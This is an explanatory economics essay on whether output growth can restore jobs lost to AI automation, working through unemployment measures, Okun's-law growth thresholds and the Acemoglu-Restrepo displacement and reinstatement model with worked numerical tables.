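# Can economic growth alone restore employment when automation displaces workers faster than new jobs appear?

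## What does it mean for growth to restore employment?

Economic growth is a rise in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Most governments treat it as the main remedy for unemployment, reasoning that firms have to hire when customers buy more. Critics doubt that this remedy will keep working if machines, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), take over work faster than employers find new work for people. They argue that output could then rise year after year while many of the people replaced by machines stayed out of work.

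Well-informed people disagree about how AI will affect employment. Michael Barr and Lisa Cook, both governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave speeches on AI in February 2026. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) assumed as his base case a painful but fairly short disruption, after which the labour market would create new jobs. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) was hopeful about the long run but warned that growth could stay strong while unemployment rose. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* places this forecast alongside many earlier warnings that did not come true.

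Much of this disagreement is about the future of the technology and can't be settled yet. But some of it comes from people using the words "growth", "unemployment" and "work" in more than one sense.

### Two kinds of growth

Potential output is what an economy would produce at full employment. In a recession, actual output falls below it because there are too few customers to keep people and machines busy, and a recovery brings output back up. Potential output can also rise when the workforce grows, firms add equipment, or somebody finds a better way of doing things. People call both kinds of increase growth, and the usual figure for gross domestic product (the total value of what a country produces) combines them.

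In an economy of 100 million workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods and services a year, potential output is $10 trillion. If frightened households and firms cut their spending to $9.5 trillion, employers need only 95 million workers, and 5 million people lose their jobs. When spending returns to $10 trillion, the jobs return too. This kind of recovery restores employment almost by definition, because employers are taking back labour they had stopped using.

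Now suppose that better machinery raises output per worker by 5%, so potential output rises to $10.5 trillion. If spending also rises to $10.5 trillion, all 100 million people stay in work. If spending stays at $10 trillion, employers need only about 95 million workers, roughly as many as in the recession, even though output has not fallen. The example optimistically assumes that each extra dollar of spending requires as much labour as the last. If machines make most of the additional output, hiring may lag even when spending keeps up.

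The United States in late 2026 was a mild case of output growing without much hiring. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, described a "new normal" of slow job growth in which rising productivity accounts for more of the growth in output. He added that this did not mean no jobs were available (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

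### Which unemployment can stimulus cure?

When households worried about a recession put off buying cars, a worker on a car assembly line may lose a job. The plant and the worker's skills are still there, so the carmaker will need the worker again once orders pick up. Economists call this cyclical unemployment, which comes from too little spending. When printing firms went digital, more orders could not restore a typesetter's job, because the firms no longer needed anyone to set type by hand. The typesetter had to learn another trade, move away or settle for lower pay. This is structural unemployment, which remains even when spending is adequate, because workers and available jobs do not match or because employers do not find the labour worth hiring at the going wage.

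Governments and central banks use stimulus to reduce cyclical unemployment, cutting interest rates, cutting taxes or raising public spending so that customers return. Barr says monetary policy can deal with a downturn in the business cycle but cannot change the structural factors behind long-run employment. Cook says a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean that the economy has spare capacity, so lower interest rates might push up inflation while reducing unemployment.

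It is hard to tell the two kinds apart while events are unfolding, as Barr also concedes. In 2010, with US unemployment at about 9.5%, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, suggested that mismatch could account for as much as three percentage points of it. Other economists objected that unemployment had risen in nearly every industry and group of workers, which is what a general shortage of spending would produce. Kocherlakota later changed his mind, and by 2019 the rate had fallen below 4%.

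That episode suggests that the cause of a layoff is a poor guide to whether the resulting unemployment is cyclical or structural. If spending is strong enough, a typesetter replaced by a machine may find another employer who is short of staff and willing to train them. Conversely, a car worker who waits years for a recovery may lose skills and contacts, so that cyclical unemployment becomes structural. A more useful test is whether higher spending would get the person hired without setting off inflation.

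### How would anyone know that employment had been restored?

Under one common definition, an economy is at full employment when it has no cyclical unemployment. Some people are still out of work, either because they are moving between jobs or because their unemployment is structural. A closely related measure is the natural rate of unemployment, the rate below which inflation tends to rise. Economists have to estimate this rate, and their estimates are poor. In one well-known study of the United States, the estimated range was 4.3 to 7.3%, which is too wide to guide policy.

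By both measures, growth could restore full employment without returning employment to its earlier level. If machines made a tenth of the workforce not worth hiring, the natural rate would rise, and the economy would still count as fully employed with those people out of work. Barr says that lasting displacement could mean higher unemployment even in an economy operating close to its potential.

The third measure, the employment-to-population ratio, avoids the problem by counting the share of people who have jobs. It also includes people who lose a job and give up looking for another, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. The official US jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks (those expecting recall from a layoff need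 not look). The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a percentage of the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed, so people who stop looking drop out of both parts of the fraction.

The table below shows how much difference this can make, using October 2026 figures for the civilian population aged 16 and over. The first column gives the actual numbers, and the other two give the numbers that would result if two million of those people lost their jobs to machines.

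| | October 2026 | Two million lose jobs and keep looking | Two million lose jobs and stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed (millions) | 163.6 | 161.6 | 161.6 |
| Unemployed (millions) | 7.1 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 59.3% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

The loss of work is the same in the last two columns, but the unemployment rate hardly changes if people stop looking for jobs. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, including 448,000 "discouraged workers" who had stopped searching because they believed there was no work for them. Counting all 6.0 million as unemployed would raise the rate from 4.1% to about 7.4%, though not all of them were available to start work.

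Something like the last column seemed to happen the following month. Payrolls fell by 6,000, against forecasts of a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the household survey showed employment rising by only 22,000 while the labour force shrank by 178,000. Rainey quotes one economist who read the report as a sign of an economy at or near full employment, and another who called it "shockingly weak".

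The economists in Lichtenberg's article attribute the shrinking supply of workers to ageing and lower immigration, so these numbers should not be read as evidence of hidden automation. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that the number of new jobs needed to hold unemployment steady fell from about 250,000 a month in 2023 to roughly 10,000 by July 2025. The monthly changes are also far smaller than the roughly 650,000 at which the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a change in household employment statistically significant.

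Rainey's further claim that the labour force shrank by a million over the year is probably wrong. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, attributes the apparent decline to the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduces new population estimates each January without revising the older figures. In an experimental series that does revise them, the labour force grew by 337,000. For the same reason, we can conclude little from the higher employment-to-population ratio, 59.6%, that the bureau reported for November 2025.

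That ratio falls when more people retire, even if every employer is desperate for staff, as the blog The Dangerous Economist (2025) points out. Many economists therefore prefer the ratio for people aged 25 to 54. It was 80.6% in January 2020, just before the pandemic, and Berger gives 80.7% for November 2026. This is decent evidence that automation had not yet put large numbers of mid-career people out of work. It is much weaker evidence about people under 25, and Barr singles out early-career workers as perhaps already feeling the effects of AI.

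Full employment has been a political goal since the 1940s, and Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, complains that people debating AI have lost sight of it. Anyone who takes up the goal again will need to say which measure of employment they mean. The employment-to-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54 is the best single guide to whether growth restores jobs lost to automation, but employment among young people needs a separate look.

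### From tasks to jobs to total employment

Automation happens when a machine takes over a task that workers used to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, contrasts this with augmentation, in which technology makes workers more productive at tasks they keep. Both definitions are about tasks, not whole jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to perform, and total employment is the number of people who have a job. People who forecast mass unemployment often estimate job losses directly from what machines can do, without working out how automating tasks changes jobs and how those changes affect total employment.

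Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years software would read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, which spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. Yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check findings against a patient's history, judge urgency, discuss the results with others and sign the report.

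The radiology case shows that a machine can take over part of a job without eliminating the job. It does not show that AI created the demand for radiologists, much of which comes from an ageing population, and we can infer little from it about a machine that can do the whole job.

Whether automation reduces total employment depends on how customers and other employers respond, so nobody can predict it from the technology alone. As Tadepalli argues, automation may make a product so much cheaper that customers buy far more of it and its producers need more workers. If producers instead need fewer workers, those they let go may find jobs in another industry.

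### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The traditional reply to fears about automation is that they wrongly assume an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every hour a machine takes over is lost to people. When automation makes goods cheaper, buyers have money left to spend on other things, which creates work for the people who provide them. Farming's share of American workers fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000 without a matching rise in unemployment.

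A careful sceptic can doubt that growth will restore employment without assuming, mistakenly, that the quantity of work is fixed. There may well be no end to the work that people would like done, from looking after the old to tutoring children. But it becomes a paid job for a person only if a customer can afford it, a person does it better or more cheaply than a machine, and the pay is high enough for that person to accept. Those conditions can fail even while the quantity of work grows. Americans, for example, make far more telephone calls than they did in 1950 but employ hardly any operators to connect them.

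Displaced telephone operators found other work, and optimists argue that displaced workers always have. This is a serious argument from history, but the pattern is not logically guaranteed to hold when machines can also learn the new tasks. John Maynard Keynes, who introduced the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1930, used it to describe unemployment that arises when ways of saving labour are found faster than new uses for it. He expected the problem to be temporary. Because it depends on relative speed, it can occur even if the amount of work to be done is unlimited.

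### Three versions of the sceptical claim

People who say growth will not bring the jobs back may mean any of three things, and each would need different evidence.

The mildest explanation is that growth is too slow. Faster growth would create jobs, but machines keep raising output per worker, so employers can meet a modest increase in sales with their existing staff. Employment begins to rise only once output growth passes a certain rate, the employment threshold, and automation raises that rate. Anyone who accepts this explanation should favor faster growth.

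Others think that growth helps, but too late. Cook raises the possibility that displacement comes before job creation, so that unemployment rises and people leave the labour force in the meantime. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they also estimate that about 11 million workers (6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. These projections depend heavily on how fast firms adopt the technology. If they are roughly right, faster growth would be of limited use to a 55-year-old clerk without some help in moving to a new occupation.

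The strongest version is that growth stops helping employment altogether. Barr describes a "jobless boom" in which AI spreads very fast, output soars, and a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". He treats this as one scenario among several and thinks that research so far fits gradual adoption better. The jobless boom requires a much bolder assumption than the milder versions do, namely that many people have no task left that an employer would rather pay them to do than give to a machine, so extra spending would mostly buy more machines.

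All three versions would look alike in their early years, with output rising and hiring flat. Later changes in hiring would distinguish them. If hiring picks up as soon as growth accelerates, growth had merely been too slow. If it picks up only after years of expansion, once workers have retrained or moved, the delay was the problem. There would be good reason to accept the strongest version only if employment stayed the same after a long and rapid expansion.

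## How fast must output grow before employment rises?

An economy's output equals the number of people at work multiplied by the average amount each of them produces. If output and output per worker both rise by 3% in a year, the same number of people can produce everything, and nobody needs to hire. For small changes the relationship comes down to a subtraction:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

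Employment rises only when output grows faster than output per worker. Economists call this relationship an identity because it follows from the definition of output per worker, so it holds in every country and every year. If output grows by 3% and output per worker grows by 1.5%, employment rises by about 1.5%. If output per worker grows by 4% instead, employment falls by about 1%.

Output per worker depends in turn on how much people produce in an hour and how many hours they work, so we can split the last term in two:

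growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour − growth in hours per worker

Suppose output per hour rises by 4% but the average worker works 1% fewer hours. Output per worker then rises by only about 3%, so output growth of about 3% is enough to keep employment steady. Shorter hours spread the same work over more people. Whether each worker earns less depends on what happens to hourly pay.

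### Two thresholds

The employment threshold therefore equals the growth in output per worker. The threshold for reducing unemployment is higher if the labour force is growing, because employers have to absorb the newcomers before the unemployment rate can fall. It equals the growth in output per worker plus the growth of the labour force.

The table below starts from a labour force of 105 million, of whom 100 million have jobs and 5 million (4.8%) do not. The labour force grows by 1% over the year.

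| | Output per worker +1.5%, output +3% | Output per worker +4%, output +3% | Output per worker +4%, output +4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment threshold | 1.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Unemployment threshold | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Employed after a year (millions) | 101.5 | 99.0 | 100.5 |
| Unemployed after a year (millions) | 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

In the last column, output growth falls between the two thresholds. Half a million more people have jobs, but unemployment also rises.

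Researchers do not always distinguish the employment threshold from the unemployment threshold. *Okun's Law in Austria* (Christl, Köppl-Turyna and Kucsera, 2017) uses "employment threshold" for the growth rate that holds unemployment steady. Most published estimates are of the unemployment threshold, which is the higher of the two.

### Okun's law

We can calculate the threshold from the identity only once we know how fast output per worker grew. To estimate it in advance, economists use a pattern that Arthur Okun reported in 1962. Using US data from 1947 to 1960, he found that each extra percentage point of unemployment went with about 3% less output.

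The gap form of Okun's law compares both variables with their long-run levels:

unemployment rate − natural rate = β × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which actual output is above or below potential output. The Okun coefficient, β, is negative. If β is −0.5 and output is 2% below potential, unemployment is about one percentage point above its natural rate.

In *Okun's Law*, Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2016) use US data from 1948 to 2013 to estimate how output affects employment and unemployment. When output rises by 1% relative to its long-run level, employment rises by only about 0.67%, because hiring is costly and firms first get longer hours or more effort from their existing staff. When employment rises by 1%, the unemployment rate falls by only about 0.73 points, because better prospects draw more people into the labour force. Together, these estimates imply that a 1% rise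 in output relative to its long-run level lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.5 points, a coefficient of about −0.5.

The growth form needs no estimate of potential output:

change in unemployment rate = α + β × output growth

Here α is the change in unemployment in a period of zero growth. Marth (2015) points out in *How strong is the correlation between unemployment and growth really?* that α is normally positive because productivity and the labour force keep growing even when output does not. Setting the change in unemployment to zero gives the unemployment threshold, −α/β. Okun's quarterly estimates were 0.3 for α and −0.3 for β, so US output had to grow by 1% a quarter, or about 4% a year, just to stop unemployment rising.

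Christopoulos, McAdam and Tzavalis (2019), in *Exploring Okun's law asymmetry*, note that the two forms of Okun's law are equivalent if the natural rate and the growth of potential output are both constant. In that case, the unemployment threshold is the growth rate of potential output. If automation raised that rate from 2.5% to 5% a year, the threshold would rise by the same amount, and an equation estimated on the earlier years would badly understate it.

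### Estimates by country

Ramos, Sanromá and Ye (2025), in *Do labour market reforms reduce the output growth threshold of Okun's law?*, estimated the growth form for 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using annual data up to 2019. They then repeated the estimates over moving 12-year windows to see how the threshold had changed. The table shows some of their results.

| Country | Data from | Change in unemployment rate per extra point of growth | Threshold, whole period | Threshold, last 12 years |
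|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 1964 | −0.12 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Turkey | 1961 | −0.08 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Japan | 1961 | −0.02 | 4.3% | −0.5% |
| Ireland | 1991 | −0.25 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| France | 1961 | −0.10 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Australia | 1965 | −0.31 | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Spain | 1978 | −0.79 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| United Kingdom | 1961 | −0.24 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Germany | 1993 | −0.17 | 0.6% | −6.7% |

Unemployment begins to fall once growth passes a threshold, but how quickly it falls can differ between countries with similar thresholds. Spain and the United Kingdom have almost the same threshold over the whole period, yet growth one percentage point above it lowered unemployment by about 0.8 percentage points in Spain and only 0.24 in the United Kingdom.

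In 24 of the 25 countries (all but Turkey), the threshold was lower in the last 12 years than over the whole period. This counts against the view that automation had already been pushing the threshold up by 2019. The decline isn't necessarily good news, though, because Ramos and colleagues attribute it mainly to slower growth of productivity and the labour force. Japan, for example, needs little growth to hold unemployment steady partly because its population is ageing and its productivity has stagnated.

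Some of these estimates are unreliable. Germany's implies that output could shrink by 6.7% a year without raising unemployment, which is implausible. The threshold is calculated by dividing by the estimated slope, so a small slope can produce absurd values. Germany also used short-time work schemes to keep people in their jobs when output fell. Japan's equation accounts for only 7% of the variation in unemployment changes. In Austria, Christl and colleagues put the threshold at 4.4% for 1970–1995 and 2.8% for 1995–2014, but the 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 1.4% to 4.2%. Using quarterly data, they estimated about 3% for the five years to early 2015, whereas Ramos and colleagues estimate 1% for the 12 years to 2019.

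### Can labour market reform lower the threshold?

Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the threshold fell after each of 32 large reform packages, allowing for changes in productivity and labour-force growth. It fell by a statistically significant amount after 21 of them. Many of these reforms made it easier to dismiss workers or hire them on temporary contracts, and some cut unemployment benefits or moved wage bargaining to individual firms. Spain's 2012 package, which did several of these things, lowered the threshold by an estimated 1.4 points. Thresholds rose in Latvia and Turkey, where new laws had made the labour market less flexible. The other nine reforms, including Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003–2005, had no clear effect.

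This evidence is only suggestive, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the reform's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. Ramos and colleagues also advise caution about Greece, where the underlying equation fits poorly.

Such gains may be temporary. With productivity and labour-force growth held fixed, the identity allows little permanent reduction in the threshold unless working hours keep falling. A reform can still reduce the natural rate of unemployment, say from 10% to 7%. During that transition, unemployment falls at growth rates that used to keep it steady, so the measured threshold drops. Once the natural rate settles at 7%, the threshold should return to roughly where it was. The reform would have cut unemployment by three points without permanently reducing the growth needed to offset automation.

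### Is the law stable?

The Okun coefficient differs between countries. Ball and colleagues estimate it at −0.16 in Japan, where large firms traditionally offered lifetime employment, and −0.82 in Spain, where many workers have temporary contracts. In VoxEU's *Jobs and growth are still linked*, the same economists suggest that Switzerland's coefficient is small because foreign workers leave when jobs disappear. They say they cannot explain Austria's, the smallest of all. For the euro area as a whole, *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) gives a range of −0.55 to −0.60.

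Economists disagree more about whether the coefficient is stable over time within a country. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *An Unstable Okun's Law, Not the Best Rule of Thumb* (2012) warns that the law is unstable and therefore potentially misleading. In Okun's day, a third of any fall in output relative to trend showed up as lower productivity, because firms kept staff they did not currently need. Gordon (2010), in *The Demise of Okun's Law and of Procyclical Fluctuations*, finds that this effect had almost vanished in the United States after the mid-1980s and that hours of work had become much more sensitive to output. He blames a loss of bargaining power that made American workers "disposable".

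Ball and colleagues estimate that the US coefficient went from −0.48 before 1984 to −0.62 afterwards, but they think the change is too small to matter much. Allowing for it hardly improves the fit, since an equation with one fixed coefficient already accounts for about 87% of the variation in cyclical unemployment. Okun's ratio of three to one is also commonly said to have become two to one. Brookings' *Okun’s Law Says We’re Growing Well Below Our Economic Potential* attributes this to changes in the economy, such as the shrinking share of manufacturing jobs. Ball and colleagues, however, show that Okun's own specification gives nearly the same coefficient on data up to 2013 as on data up to 1960. Okun's estimate was lower than modern ones because he ignored the few quarters firms take to adjust their staff.

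Delays also explain why the US coefficient turned slightly positive between mid-2022 and late 2025, as if growth raised unemployment. In the Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026), Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski added the previous two quarters of output growth and unemployment changes to the equation, and the anomaly disappeared. This is good evidence against a sudden break in the relationship, but weaker evidence against slow structural change, because an equation that uses recent changes in unemployment to predict the next one will partly adapt to any gradual drift.

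Ball and colleagues seem to be right that the law still describes business cycles well. For the United States, moreover, the instability that critics have found mostly runs against the sceptics of growth, since unemployment now responds more strongly to output than it used to. (Across 20 countries the average response weakened somewhat, from −0.44 in 1980–1996 to −0.34 in 1997–2013.)

But this dispute is mostly about β, the slope, and faster automation would raise the threshold even if the slope never changed. The gap form is especially poor at detecting a rise in the threshold. When machines raise potential output, the equation measures the output gap from the new, higher level. Researchers also often estimate the natural rate by smoothing the actual unemployment rate, so a slow rise in technological unemployment would look like a rise in the natural rate, and Okun's law would still fit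 the data. A stable Okun coefficient is therefore a reason to expect stimulus to work in a recession, but it offers little reassurance about automation.

### What the arithmetic cannot show

The identity alone cannot be used to show how many jobs productivity growth eliminated. In the second column of the first table, output grew by 3%, output per worker by 4%, and employment fell by 1%. If output per worker had grown by only 1.5% and output had still grown by 3%, employment would have risen by 1.5%. Attributing that 2.5-point difference in employment growth to productivity assumes that output would have grown just as fast without the productivity gains.

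That argument assumes that output would have grown by 3% even without the better machines. But goods would then have cost more, and customers might have bought less. If output had grown by only 0.5%, employment would still have fallen by 1%, and the machines would have caused no net job loss. The identity holds in both cases because it contains no information about what output would have been without the machines.

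Layoffs can also raise productivity, because average output per worker rises when a firm in trouble lays off its least productive workers. So a jump in productivity can accompany very different outcomes for employment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* contrasts the late 1990s, when US productivity rose while output grew by about 5% a year, with the productivity spike after the 2009 financial crisis, which came with a "jobless recovery".

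Productivity can also grow without automation. If a manufacturer moves its most labour-intensive work abroad, output per remaining worker at home can rise even if the company installs no new machines. For this kind of reason, Houseman (2018) warns in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* against drawing causal conclusions from productivity statistics.

A causal account has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the new technology. It needs a change in productivity that did not result from hiring or local demand, and it has to follow the effects beyond the industry where the change began. Autor and Salomons (2018) attempted this in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, using four decades of data from several countries. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain, and used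 only the movements that an industry had in common across countries, so a boom or a strike in one country should not affect the measure much. They then traced the effects on the industry's own sales, its suppliers and customers, the mix of industries and total spending.

In an earlier version of this research, Autor and Salomons found that productivity growth reduced employment in the industry where it occurred, but that gains elsewhere in the economy more than offset the loss. This is much better evidence than the identity provides, and it favours the optimists. Its main weakness is that total factor productivity also rises for reasons unrelated to machines, such as better management, and if such improvements spread across countries at the same time, the method cannot separate them from automation.

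## How can automation raise output and still reduce the demand for workers?

Automation takes tasks away from people, but it can also create work for them by making goods cheaper. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) compare these two effects using a model in which firms produce goods by completing many separate tasks.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) uses the example of making a shirt, which involves spinning, weaving, dyeing, design, accounting, transport and sales. For each task, it explains, a firm compares the cost of using a person with the cost of using a machine and chooses the cheaper. Suppose a worker who earns $30 an hour can inspect 60 shirts in that time, at a cost of 50 cents a shirt. The firm will replace the worker if a camera system can do the job for 45 cents a shirt,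 but not if it costs 55 cents. If the wage rose to $36, the worker would cost 60 cents a shirt, and the firm would switch even to the 55-cent system.

Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange the tasks along a line, starting with those that machines do best relative to people. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do everything from there to the end of the line, N. The line always has a length of one, because each new task at the far end replaces an old one at the start. Automation moves I to the right, and new tasks for people move N to the right. If buyers spend the same fraction of their money on every task, then

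labour share = N − I

so people who do 60% of the tasks earn 60% of the income. More general versions of the model allow spending to shift between tasks as their prices change, but automation still lowers the labour share.

The wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers, equals output multiplied by the labour share. For small changes,

growth in wage bill ≈ growth in output + growth in labour share

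Automation reduces labour's share of income because people have fewer tasks to do (the displacement effect). It also raises output because firms automate only when a machine is cheaper than a worker (the productivity effect). If the displacement effect is larger, output grows while the total demand for labour falls.

New tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share of income, which is called the reinstatement effect. They also raise output, so in this model they always increase the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo think new tasks explain why two centuries of automation have not left workers with a tiny share of income. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

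### How much growth would be enough?

In the earlier example, 100 million workers produce $10 trillion a year. If the labour share is 60%, the wage bill is $6 trillion, or $60,000 per worker. If automation then reduces the labour share to 54% and output stays the same, the wage bill falls to $5.4 trillion. Output has to rise by 11%, to $11.1 trillion ($6 trillion divided by 0.54), to bring the wage bill back to $6 trillion. If output rises by less than that, workers still earn less in total than they did before automation.

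A smaller wage bill can mean fewer jobs, lower pay or both, depending on how flexible wages are. The table below shows the two extremes and a middle case. In the middle case, employment falls by 0.5% for every 1% fall in wages, because some people stop working when pay is lower. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) takes this value from earlier research. At this value, lower wages account for about two-thirds of the fall in the wage bill, and lower employment accounts for the rest.

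| Output after automation | Wage bill | Jobs if wages stay at $60,000 | Average wage if everyone keeps a job | Middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion (no growth) | $5.4 trillion | 90.0 million | $54,000 | 96.5 million jobs at $55,900 |
| $10.5 trillion (+5%) | $5.67 trillion | 94.5 million | $56,700 | 98.1 million jobs at $57,800 |
| $11.1 trillion (+11%) | $6.0 trillion | 100 million | $60,000 | 100 million jobs at $60,000 |

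These figures take output as given, but job losses would reduce output, and a shift of income from wages to profits might reduce spending.

Growth of 11% is enough to keep everyone employed only if wages do not rise. If the average wage rose by 5% to $63,000, output would have to grow by about 17% to support 100 million jobs, because output per worker equals the average wage divided by the labour share. A fall in the labour share therefore raises the growth needed to keep everyone employed even when wages stay the same, and rising wages raise it further.

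Flexible wages probably protect fewer jobs than the middle case suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country, and compared how the groups fared between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person by about 8%. In some estimates, hours fell more than wages. Their model cannot easily produce such large effects on employment, and they suspect this is because it assumes that labour markets are competitive.

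### So-so automation

A firm has reason to install a machine that is even slightly cheaper than a worker. The worker loses the task whether the machine saves 5% of the cost or 90%, but the economy gains much more if it saves 90%. For this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that "brilliant" technologies threaten employment less than "so-so" ones, which replace people but save little. One of their examples is automated customer service, which has replaced human agents even though most people consider it poor. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of self-checkout, where customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do, and contrasts it with the car factories of the early twentieth century, whose productivity gains were large enough to create jobs in the oil, steel and chemical industries.

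The table below applies the formulas to the simplest version of the model. Machines take over 1% of all tasks, so the labour share falls from 60% to 59%. On its own, this fall would reduce the wage bill by 1.7%.

| Cost saving on the automated tasks | Rise in output, fixed capital | Change in wage bill, fixed capital | Change in wage bill, capital freely available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | −1.6% | +0.1% |
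| 30% | 0.4% | −1.3% | +0.6% |
| 80% | 1.6% | −0.1% | +2.7% |
| 90% | 2.3% | +0.6% | +3.9% |

If the economy has a fixed stock of capital, a machine must cut the cost of a task by about 81% before the wage bill rises. Acemoglu and colleagues assume an average saving of 30%, based on estimates for industrial robots in US manufacturing. At that level, the wage bill falls by 1.3%.

But if firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, they keep adding machines, and a 30% saving eventually raises output by 2.3% instead of 0.4%. This more than makes up for the lost tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues show that under these conditions automation always raises the average wage, provided that markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. In the earlier example, output would rise by at least the necessary 11% without government help.

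This is a strong point for the optimists. Anyone who claims that automation reduces the total demand for labour has to explain what prevents this. One possibility is that investment takes years to catch up, or that capital becomes more expensive as firms compete for it. Another is that the displaced workers may have been earning more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a machine that costs $28 an hour replaces a worker who earns $30 but would produce only $20 an hour in the next best job. The firm saves $2 an hour, but the machine uses $28 of resources to free labour worth $20.

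Automation can raise average wages while lowering the wages of many workers. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that automation between 1980 and 2016 raised average US wages by 4.4% and the wages of people with postgraduate degrees by 22.9%, but lowered those of high-school graduates by 4.3% and those of people who had not finished high school by 8.1%. They assume that every group keeps some tasks that no machine can do, so their model cannot rule out the "jobless boom" that Barr describes.

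High output per worker is a poor guide to whether a firm will hire. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that employers care about how much one more worker would add, and automation can raise average output per worker without raising that amount. A fully automated factory with a single security guard has very high output per worker, but a second guard would add almost nothing.

How much a firm saves by automating depends on wages as well as on the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation may have done less harm to workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States because those countries have ageing workforces and were short of production workers. If they are right, automation is more likely to help workers where staff are scarce than where wages are low and many people are out of work. Because the US government taxes employment while subsidising equipment, a firm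 there may also profit from a machine that saves the economy nothing.

The argument about so-so automation applies to comparisons between machines that take over the same number of tasks. A highly productive technology that could do half of all tasks would displace far more people than self-checkout does, and its larger savings might not make up for that. AI will therefore not necessarily be good for employment, even if it works very well.

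### What happened in the United States?

Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to explain why the US wage bill per person grew more slowly after 1987 than before. They split the growth of the wage bill into several parts, using data on 43 private industries for 1947–1987 and 61 for 1987–2017.

They measured the productivity effect as growth in GDP per person. They then calculated how much the wage bill had changed because activity moved between industries with different labour shares. Within each industry, they estimated how much the labour share would have changed solely because wages rose or fell relative to the cost of capital. They attributed the rest of the change in the labour share to changes in tasks. They counted this remainder as displacement if it was negative over a five-year window and as reinstatement if it was positive.

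Shifts in activity between industries mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century. Between about 1850 and 1870, the labour share in American agriculture fell from 33% to 17% as farmers bought horse-drawn reapers and harvesters. But activity was moving to manufacturing and other industry, where the labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. After 1947, shifts between industries made little difference because services and manufacturing had similar labour shares. The table omits both these shifts and the small effect of changes in relative costs, so its rows do not add up exactly.

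| Average contribution per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the four decades after the Second World War, automation took tasks from workers at a substantial rate, but new tasks made up for almost all of the loss. After 1987, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly. The gap between displacement and the creation of new tasks, 0.35% a year, reduced the demand for labour by about 10% over the three decades. In manufacturing, displacement alone was about 1.1% a year.

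These losses slowed the growth of the wage bill, but it still rose. Growth in GDP per person of about 0.35% a year would have been enough to offset them, and actual growth was more than four times as fast. But this average obscures a later slowdown, as the wage bill per person barely grew after 2000.

Slow growth also seems to have been a bigger problem than automation. Growth of the wage bill fell by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Slower growth in GDP per person accounts for almost 0.9 points of this, and the changes in displacement and reinstatement account for about 0.3. This fits the mildest version of the sceptical claim, that growth has been too slow, much better than the strongest. But the two causes may be connected. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks raise productivity, so a shortage of them would also slow growth.

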